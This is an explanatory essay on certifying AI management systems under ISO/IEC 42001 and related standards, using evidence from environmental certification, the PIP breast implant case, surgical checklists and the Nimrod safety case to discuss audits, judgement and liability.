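The provider hires a certification body, whose auditors read the provider's documents, interview its staff and sample its records. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year. Because the provider chooses and pays the certification body, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one.

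Accreditation is meant to prevent this. An accreditation body, usually national, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, and a buyer can check whether it has accredited the certification body named on a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025).

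The extra rules deal partly with auditors' competence. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that this certification market is new and that auditors need specific skills. An experienced factory auditor might not notice that a provider had tested its software with an unsuitable fairness metric. Even with better auditors, nobody in this chain has to measure how the software treats applicants. The accreditation body checks the certification body, which checks the provider's management system, and the provider tests the software.

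### How many firms have a certificate?

A reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates doesn't seem to be available. ISO runs an annual survey of certificates, but the 2024 edition, summarised in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. It covers 16 other standards, with these totals for the three that matter most here:

| Standard | Certificates in the 2024 survey |
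|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001, environment | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, information security | 96,709 |

The ISO 9001 total apparently rose by 76% in a year, from 837,978 in the 2023 survey, but it is unlikely that so many firms suddenly got certified. Mesopartner, a development consultancy, points out that important certification bodies take part in the survey in some years and not in others, which makes the totals hard to compare over time.

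Several well-known AI developers have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also lists Anthropic, IBM's Granite models and UiPath, which makes automation software. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate, from January 2025, the first of its kind, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. Both firms were certified before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

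A buyer needs to check what a certificate covers. AWS's certificate covered four services when it was announced, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives other firms access to AI models. A provider that built hiring software on Bedrock could truthfully tell employers that its supplier was certified. But the certificate would concern how AWS manages Bedrock, and an employer could easily mistake it for an outside check of the hiring software.

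### Evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

There is no good evidence yet on whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes even the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, which report that organisations gained greater resilience, a better reputation and more trust from customers after implementing the standard. These are good reasons for a firm to get certified, but a firm can gain its customers' trust without making its product safer. The clinical study also appeared within about a year of the standard, so the researchers had little time to observe lasting effects.

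A useful study would compare an outcome such as wrongful rejections at certified and uncertified providers, before and after certification. That would be difficult now because nobody collects such figures across the industry. Researchers have done comparable work on older management standards, where governments already kept records of pollution or company survival.

### Selection bias

The main difficulty in these studies is that firms choose whether to get certified, and better firms may be more likely to do so. Suppose there are 100 careful software firms, which average two serious faults a year, and 100 careless ones, which average six. Eighty of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones get certified, and this doesn't change how they work. Certified firms would still average 2.8 serious faults a year, compared with 5.2 for uncertified firms.

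Certified firms: (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2.8 faults a year

Uncertified firms: (20 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.2 faults a year

The certified firms have little more than half as many faults as the uncertified ones, even though certification had no effect. A buyer could still use the certificate to find a careful firm, but a government would not halve the number of faults by requiring every firm to get one.

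In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) addressed this problem by matching companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, in a study of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, such as size or industry, but it can miss others. For example, a company with unusually good managers might adopt the standard and survive for unrelated reasons. Survival also matters most to a company's owners and staff, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of what the company sells.

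### Twenty-five days a year

Potoski and Prakash came closer to measuring a benefit to the public. They examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules.

The simple difference was small. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (Even this gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 facilities, which can't be right if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.)

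The researchers then used a two-step model. The first step estimated how likely each facility was to join, using factors including its size, past compliance, emissions, inspections and neighbourhood. The second step estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for the reasons facilities join. This time, certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

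The estimate is larger than the simple difference because, according to the model, the facilities that joined would otherwise have had worse records than the rest. This is the opposite of the usual worry about selection bias, but it is plausible here because facilities were more likely to join if they had received more inspections or had mixed records rather than perfect or terrible ones. A facility in some trouble with regulators has more to gain from a better reputation.

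Most of the 25 days therefore depends on the correction. It assumes, among other things, that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American rules mostly specify equipment and reporting rather than amounts of pollution. They also tried several other models, and certification was associated with better compliance in all of them, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

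They also acknowledge that they didn't know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, and that they measured compliance rather than pollution. They don't claim that ISO 14001 would have worked if the law had been weaker. These facilities faced inspectors who could fine them, so a management system that caught violations early had obvious value. Providers of hiring software in the EU don't yet face most of the equivalent duties.

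It is also unclear how much the certificate itself contributes. *The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* used survey data on manufacturers in seven countries and corrected for selection bias. It linked three types of environmental management system to reductions in waste and pollution, but found no strong evidence that those with ISO 14001 certificates did better than the others. If the same is true of AI, a provider that manages its risks well could get much of the benefit without paying for an audit. Without the audit, though, an employer would find it harder to tell whether the provider was managing its risks well.

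### Certificates without the practice

A firm can also pass an audit without changing much. It might update its records in the weeks before the auditor's visit and then neglect them until the next one. The hiring software's provider could hold a monthly meeting on fairness and keep detailed minutes, while its engineers never hear about its decisions.

Aravind and Christmann studied this problem with ISO 14001 in 2011. They separated certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly from those that had put little time or money into it, a difference buyers couldn't see from the certificate alone. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that the low-effort group's environmental performance was not significantly different from that of uncertified facilities. The thorough group did better than uncertified facilities, but certified facilities as a whole did not.

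An audit result can hide a similar difference in AI. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks the standard's clauses into 159 questions and adds a score for how well an organisation carries out each practice, including whether it monitors and improves the practice. In a trial audit of an invented company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles, 89.9% of the entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries were rated "high assurance". With other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

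These percentages, which come from a made-up company and made-up records, show how an auditor could correctly record that a practice meets the standard even when the firm carries it out too weakly for a system that could kill someone. They can't show how common this gap is in real firms. The researchers stress that their own score still comes from audit records and does not replace technical tests of the vehicles.

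### The PIP breast implants

The best-known example of a dangerous product made under an approved quality system is a medical device, the silicone breast implant made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell its implants in the EU, PIP needed a notified body to check its quality system, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

Around 2000, PIP's managers decided to save money by filling some of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. They chose the implants at random, kept large purchases of industrial gel out of the company's records, and falsified invoices to suggest that PIP had bought enough medical gel, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected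 PIP's business records or had the implants examined. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

PIP went bankrupt, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required.

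In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (case C-219/15, *Schmitt*), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the maker's business records. However, it must act with due diligence, and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which can include withdrawing the certificate. The Court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national law to decide when those people can claim compensation from a notified body that has failed in its duties.

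The duty to respond to evidence is sensible, but an auditor who never examines invoices or implants is less likely to find any. Courts have disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. The German appeal court thought the fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV Rheinland to discover. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that TÜV Rheinland should have seen that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Paris also found it negligent in May 2021.

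France's highest civil court went further in 2024, holding that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). The EU's current Medical Device Regulation also requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years.

*Schmitt* was about medical devices, so it doesn't directly govern an auditor hired by a software firm for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. But that auditor could have the same difficulty, because the firm knows when the audit will happen and prepares most of the evidence.

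### Auditing a firm and testing its product

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, because it covers an organisation's process. Checking those properties requires examining the system itself.

| | Audit of the organisation | Test of the product |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | Does the company have procedures for using approved gel? | What is inside this implant? |
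| Hiring software | Does the provider have a process for testing fairness, and does it follow it? | How many qualified applicants from each group does the software reject? |
| Possible blind spot | A bad product with good paperwork | A change made after the test, or a harm nobody tested for |

A product test also depends on who chooses the sample. Suppose half of PIP's implants contained industrial gel. An inspector who picked five at random from the warehouse would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one bad implant. If PIP had picked the five, it could have made sure they were all good. Similarly, a laboratory that tests hiring software needs the version and settings that employers use, not a copy the provider has prepared for the test.

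An advantage of auditing an organisation is that the audit also deals with products it hasn't made yet, since a provider with a good management system should test each update. A buyer therefore has reason to want both an audit of the organisation and an examination of the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one way to examine a single system, the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Assessors use it like a long questionnaire to examine a system's technical properties step by step.

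The paper also warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption of conformity.

### Cost and small firms

Certification can be expensive. Setting up an environmental management system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility around 2000, according to figures that Potoski and Prakash cite. Managers at all three certified facilities they interviewed complained about the paperwork, and two large companies had hired extra staff to deal with it.

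Much of the cost of certification is no lower for a small firm. If a certificate for AI cost €50,000, it would take 5% of the revenue of a provider with annual sales of €1 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of €500 million. Large firms can also reuse existing work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company with an AI assistant for its staff, prepared for ISO/IEC 42001. The company already had formal systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment, so it began by matching the new requirements to those. A start-up with six employees would probably have none of these systems. If every large employer insisted on a certificate, the start-up might lose contracts to a bigger rival with worse software.

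The argument for certificates is that most buyers can't inspect AI systems themselves. A hotel with 40 staff can't audit its software supplier or measure false negative rates. It can at least learn from a certificate that the supplier has assigned responsibility for AI risks, has a process for assessing them, and lets an outsider check its records every year. A common minimum can also save suppliers money. If 200 employers each sent a start-up a questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, it would need 4,000 hours, or about two full-time employees for a year. One audit that all 200 accepted could easily be cheaper.

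This works only if buyers treat the certificate as a minimum. Large employers have the staff and bargaining power to ask for more, including the statement of applicability and test results by group for the version they are buying. They could also accept good independent test results from a small firm that can't yet afford a certificate. The start-up could then compete on how well its software treats applicants, and the hotel would benefit if larger employers persuaded suppliers to publish their test results.

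## What standards leave to judgement

A provider can follow every relevant standard and still have difficult decisions to make. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call the most contested of these "hard normative questions". Answering one means choosing an interpretation of a value such as equality, or deciding how much of one interest to give up for another. They examined five documents from SC 42, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found no specific ethical threshold in any of them. The technical report on bias doesn't define fairness, on the grounds that its meaning depends too much on the social context.

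Some old arguments about rules suggest that no general document could answer all of these questions, although the committees were perhaps too cautious and could have specified the thresholds.

### Where written rules run out

People have to interpret a clause before they can apply it. One of the SC 42 reports suggests that an AI system which automates a human task should do it no worse than people do. Suppose the hiring software finds 85% of qualified applicants and the average recruiter finds 80%, but among applicants with foreign degrees the software finds 60% and recruiters find 75%. It isn't clear whether this software does worse than people. The drafters could add "for any group of applicants", but then someone would have to decide what counts as a group. Adding definitions can't remove the need for interpretation, because the definitions have to be interpreted too.

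*Standardised bias?*, an article on the AI Act, explains that EU legislators deliberately left some value-laden choices to standards bodies. In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale looked for such choices in articles of the proposed Act, starting with risk management. The draft standard on risk management now leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

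In practice, most questions of interpretation are settled quickly. Two assessors might argue at length about what "no worse than people" means, but they will rarely disagree about whether a log exists. Good definitions reduce the number of disputed cases, and regulators and courts can build up decisions for later readers to follow. The need for interpretation makes disputes about a standard likely, but it is a poor reason not to write one.

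Good aims can also conflict. To test whether the hiring software treats ethnic minorities fairly, the provider needs to know which applicants belong to them, and collecting that information reduces applicants' privacy. The AI Act lets providers use such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, but somebody still has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better test. Fairness metrics can also conflict mathematically, so a clause requiring equal results for all groups on every metric would usually be impossible to meet.

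A committee could rank the aims in advance, but a ranking that suits a hospital may not suit an employer. Experts also find it hard to agree on a ranking. The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI spent nine months on its ethics guidelines without agreeing on any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should prohibit. The final text mentions only "critical concerns".

But many conflicts recur, and a standard can settle such a conflict once for everybody. For example, the rule that safe design comes before warnings prevents each provider from deciding again whether a warning would be cheaper.

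Standards also leave new cases to judgement. Aristotle observed that laws are general, so cases eventually arise that the lawmaker didn't foresee. He thought a good judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done. AI produces such cases quickly. For example, a standard might require hiring software to display a notice that a machine will rank the application. If an applicant's own AI agent fills in the form, the applicant never sees the notice, even though the provider has done exactly what the clause requires. An engineer who understood the purpose of the clause would also send the notice by email.

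A standard can deal with some new cases by requiring providers to look for hazards it doesn't list, as risk management standards do. Experienced people can struggle with new cases too, because their experience comes from old ones. Judgement about new cases can also be abused. Nearly every product team thinks its product is unusual, and a team that would rather skip a test has a motive to believe that the standard wasn't written for its kind of software.

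Finally, people can come to treat compliance with a standard as the goal. If a standard required recruiters to give a reason for each rejection they confirm, a busy recruiter could paste "insufficient experience" 300 times a day. The log would look perfect, but applicants would be no better off. They might be worse off, because managers might see the log and decide not to check the rejections themselves.

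ISO had to consider this danger when it wrote ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility. Its consumer policy committee had recommended a standard that companies could be certified against, but ISO followed an advisory group with members from business, unions, charities and developing countries, which wanted guidance only. The document contains no requirements, and ISO treats any offer to certify a company against it as a misrepresentation. Laux and colleagues cite research which concluded that ISO ruled out certification partly to stop companies using the standard as a facade.

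The drawback of that solution is that nobody can check a company against ISO 26000. A less drastic solution is to test results as well as records, for instance by planting errors for recruiters to find, preferably without the advance notice that inspectors gave PIP.

### The case against unaided judgement

Surgery provides some evidence that people don't usually judge well without standards, which makes these arguments less worrying. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tracked whether surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world took six basic precautions, including giving antibiotics at the right time and counting the sponges before finishing. Before the researchers introduced a checklist, the teams took every applicable precaution for only 34% of patients, despite their training and presumably good intentions. The rate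 ranged from 0% at two hospitals to 94% at another.

Software providers can have strong incentives to overlook poor test results. Suppose a manager learns on a Friday that the firm's hiring software performs badly for applicants over 55, and its largest customer expects delivery on Monday. If the decision depends entirely on the manager's judgement, the manager may be tempted to dismiss the result because the test sample was small. A clause forbidding release until someone has investigated gives the manager grounds to resist pressure from the sales director. Laux and colleagues expect that, without outside norms, developers and users may set thresholds that suit their commercial interests.

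Written standards can be used alongside human judgement. A short document can get people to do what they already know they should, and prompt them to think about the rest. The surgical checklist was designed to do both, and researchers have measured the results of its adoption in hospitals.

### Two studies of surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are factual, such as the patient's identity and any known allergies, but others require judgement. The surgeon has to describe any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist has to raise any concerns specific to the patient.

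Haynes and colleagues compared patients at the eight hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers told the hospitals where their practice was falling short, helped train staff and visited every site. The hospitals also adjusted the checklist to fit their own routines.

Ontario's government required hospitals to report their use of a surgical safety checklist. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative records to compare the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

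| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Source of the data | Trained collectors and clinical teams at each hospital | Administrative records |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The fall in deaths was statistically significant in the first study but not in the second. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect. But it is very hard to reconcile with deaths falling by almost half.

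One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported 98% compliance, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, thought the true figure was much lower. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he argued that when a checklist is compulsory, the person who fills it in will make sure every box is ticked. Atul Gawande, who led the development of the checklist and co-wrote the first study, compared the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. His reply, which appears in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, also pointed to Scotland, where surgical deaths had fallen to record lows. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the fall.

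Leape and Gawande may well be right, but both had reasons to defend checklists. Leape told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of them. Their explanation is also too convenient if nobody measures actual use, because supporters can blame any failure on people not using the checklist properly.

The first study may instead have exaggerated the benefit. It didn't include a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't explain the results, but teams could have changed their behaviour even when nobody was observing them. One hospital took all the applicable precautions for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to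 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could chance or the attention that came with the study.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the first study, the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the clear evidence on deaths came from the poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But this explanation doesn't account for the significant fall in complications in the rich countries.

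The Ontario figures can't settle the dispute, because a checklist that worked well but that few teams really used would reduce deaths by about as much as one that everybody used but that hardly worked. If the checklist reduced deaths by a third where teams really used it, but only a third of teams did so, deaths overall would fall by about 11%. The observed fall was about 8%.

Later research hasn't removed the uncertainty. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 assessment of such reviews, found that they consistently report fewer deaths and complications with checklists, but that confidence in their results should be "critically low". Checklists probably help when teams take them seriously, but nobody knows by how much.

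The lesson applies most strongly to AI safeguards that depend on people. A rule that a recruiter must read each CV before confirming a rejection has the same weakness as the checklist, because the recruiter can tick the box without reading. The problem could be worse in hiring, since a surgical team and its patient want the same result, while an employer may care more about speed than about a rejected applicant. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* reports that Leape preferred funding for local training and adaptation over a mandate. An employer could likewise train recruiters and let them adapt the procedure, and could also check a sample of their decisions.

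The comparison is much weaker for safeguards built into software. A program that blocks every rejection until someone has opened the CV does so whether or not the recruiter believes in the rule. Surgical researchers could also count deaths, whereas wrongful rejections mostly go unrecorded, so the failure of an AI standard could go unnoticed for much longer than that of a surgical checklist.

### Making providers publish contested choices

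Laux and colleagues propose a way to use judgement without leaving it to the provider. They doubt that standards bodies should answer hard normative questions themselves, because private committees lack the democratic authority. They also don't want these bodies to look for an existing consensus and write it down, because there may not be one and a committee can misread the sources. While ISO was drafting ISO 26000, some governments worried that its wording on the precautionary principle, which concerns how to act when evidence of harm is uncertain, could affect their obligations under international law. The drafters eventually kept mostly to well-accepted principles.

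Their alternative is "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would specify the minimum tests and documents that every provider must produce, and people closer to the decision would use them to set the thresholds. The hiring software's provider might have to supply:

- results for several fairness metrics, broken down by group
- a description of the training data and its known gaps
- an explanation of how the software reaches a ranking
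- a record of the ethical choices made during design, and the procedure for making them.

The employer, rejected applicants, charities acting for them, lawyers, courts and regulators could all ask for this material. An employer and its works council might then decide that missing qualified applicants is worse than wasting interview time, and change the cut-off score. Laux and colleagues compare this with hospitals and universities, which already have procedures for deciding ethical dilemmas case by case. A judge would see the same kinds of statistics in every discrimination case but remain free to decide what they meant.

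The proposal deals well with conflicting aims, because the provider can't hide an unfavourable metric by choosing another. It would also be easier for a committee to agree on than a threshold. But the committee would still have to decide which tests to require, and it could leave out the metric that matters most to a particular group.

A bigger difficulty is that a local decision-maker may not be fair. The employer pays for unnecessary interviews, but the applicant bears the loss from a wrongful rejection. The employer may also have no works council and nobody who can interpret a table of error rates. Two employers could set different thresholds for the same job, which Laux and colleagues would accept as sensitivity to context but an applicant might see as arbitrary. Disclosure therefore works best when someone with opposing interests, such as a union or a regulator, can read the results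 and act on them.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and place. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires one for automated vehicles. The developer has to state its safety claims, explain why they follow from the evidence, have someone independent assess the argument, and keep checking it after the vehicle enters service. The standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or road tests.

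Here is a simplified, invented part of a safety case for a driverless shuttle:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will stop for pedestrians on its route after dark. |
| Argument | It detects pedestrians from further away than its stopping distance at its top speed. |
| Evidence | It detected every test dummy at 40 metres in 500 night-time trials, and its stopping distance is 15 metres. |
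| Possible objection | All the dummies were standing adults, but the route passes a home for wheelchair users. |

This shuttle would have met a standard that required 500 trials with standing dummies. An assessor can still reject its safety case, because the evidence doesn't support the claim for this route. UL 4600 helps by listing many hazards and mistakes to consider, but the developer and the assessor have to judge which ones matter. Because it relies on this judgement, a safety case suits unusual systems better than a fixed test does.

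It also requires people willing to find the weakness. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who had led the official inquiry into the wider causes (the Nimrod Review), explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

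The Nimrod fleet's safety case took four years to produce and missed the key dangers, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's conclusion that the work had become "essentially a paperwork and ‘tick-box’ exercise". The Review judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. It also criticised a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's other safety cases.

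Safety cases are vulnerable to this because their authors start with the conclusion they want to reach. A developer whose shuttle has driven for two years without hitting anybody could easily treat the document as a formality. A safety case written dishonestly or lazily can also look more convincing than a bad checklist, because it contains pages of reasoning. In a later lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, since both can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

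A standard can't require the right attitude, but it can require practices that limit the harm from the wrong one. It could require the assessor to look for evidence against each claim, and the developer to list in advance the events that would lead it to withdraw that claim. If a claim about the shuttle depended on detecting everyone at 40 metres, failing to detect one person until 12 metres would reopen the case before anyone was hurt.

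### A standard for AI ethicists

JTC 21's EN 18274:2026 covers people who exercise judgement about AI. It sets requirements and recommendations for the knowledge, skills and attitudes of professional AI ethicists, who advise organisations on the ethics of developing and using AI. The Estonian standards body's page for the standard, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (EVS, 2026), gives 17 August 2026 as the date it took effect in Estonia. The page lists no EU law linked to the standard, which fits its role as a professional standard rather than a way to prove that a product complies with the AI Act.

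CEN's September 2025 draft, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, set out 11 competences. Five covered governance, including dealing with stakeholders and distinguishing ethical concerns from legal ones. The other six covered the life of an AI system, including impact assessment, ethics-based auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation. Ethicists had to show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by being able to carry out the work. The draft did not set levels of proficiency to separate beginners from experts. It was meant to be the basis for a certification scheme.

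A list of competences could help with several of the problems above. An ethicist who knew the main fairness metrics could notice that a provider had chosen an unsuitable one, and a trained mediator could help engineers and a union discuss the choice. Employers could use the list to avoid hiring someone whose only qualification is an interest in the subject, and universities could use it to decide what to teach. Ethicists who met its requirements could still make different decisions.

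However, the draft gave these people little power. It described them mainly as advisers and left final ethical decisions to the organisation's leaders and other relevant stakeholders. It also required moral deliberation to come from an internal committee, never from a single ethicist or even a group of them. These limits are reasonable, because a qualification in ethics doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much unfairness other people must accept. But they also mean that a provider could hire an excellent ethicist and ignore the advice.

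Under the draft, the ethicist's contract had to ensure as much independence as the work required, but the opening clauses didn't say what such a contract should contain. An ethicist whom the provider could dismiss for delaying a profitable release would have little independence. The draft required strict confidentiality but only recommended protecting whistle-blowers. It also left organisations complete discretion over the ethicist's responsibilities.

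A firm that wanted its ethicist to have influence could go further by protecting them from dismissal for unwelcome advice, letting them report directly to the board, and requiring managers to answer serious objections in writing. There would then be a record of the advice even when managers rejected it. According to Portail Qualité, JTC 21 was also developing guidance in July 2026 on tools for handling ethical issues and on training organisations in AI ethics. This guidance could help staff who have to act on an ethicist's advice.

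### Who is responsible after compliance

Professional ethics usually requires more of a system's makers than following the standards. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers puts the public's safety first, and requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. Under the ACM's code, computing professionals should follow rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to, and accept responsibility if they break one. An engineer who knows that the shuttle fails to detect wheelchair users therefore can't ethically stay silent on the grounds that the standard required tests only with standing dummies.

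Compliance affects how much blame people deserve. A developer that followed a good standard honestly, looked for other hazards and had no warning of the problem is much less blameworthy than one that never tested at night. The more careful developer may still owe the injured person compensation. The law makes a similar distinction between negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and strict product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective.

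In a negligence case, following a recognised standard is good evidence of reasonable care, but not usually conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still found these owners at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. English law gives professionals more protection if a responsible body of their peers would have acted the same way, but since *Bolitho* (1997) a court can reject the peers' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

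A developer that met the standard when it released the shuttle might learn from its own logs a month later that the cameras often miss wheelchair users at dusk. Continuing to run the shuttle would then be hard to defend as reasonable care, even with a certificate. Conversely, a developer that ignores a voluntary standard isn't automatically negligent, since it may have used a better method, but it will probably have to explain why that method was better.

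Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. A court considers whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and safety requirements are one factor in that decision. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement relevant to the harm, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker can try to disprove it. A maker that meets the requirements gets no equivalent presumption in its favour.

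The maker has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. Complying with a voluntary standard will rarely provide this defence, because the maker was free to do something safer. The presumption of conformity doesn't help either, because it applies only to the AI Act.

The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. A person wrongly rejected by the hiring software would normally have to rely on discrimination law instead. EU discrimination rules don't make compensation depend on fault, so an employer could be liable even if it had bought certified software and followed the instructions.

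Laux and colleagues warn that when standards leave hard questions open, people may blame the local users of a system, who have little influence over its design. Suppose an employer requires a recruiter to review 600 rankings in an eight-hour day, which allows 48 seconds for each. The recruiter confirms an unfair rejection, and the log records that a human approved it. Some recruiters may deserve blame for carelessness, but an investigator who looked only at the name in the log would miss that the employer chose the workload and the provider designed a screen that made approval the easiest option.
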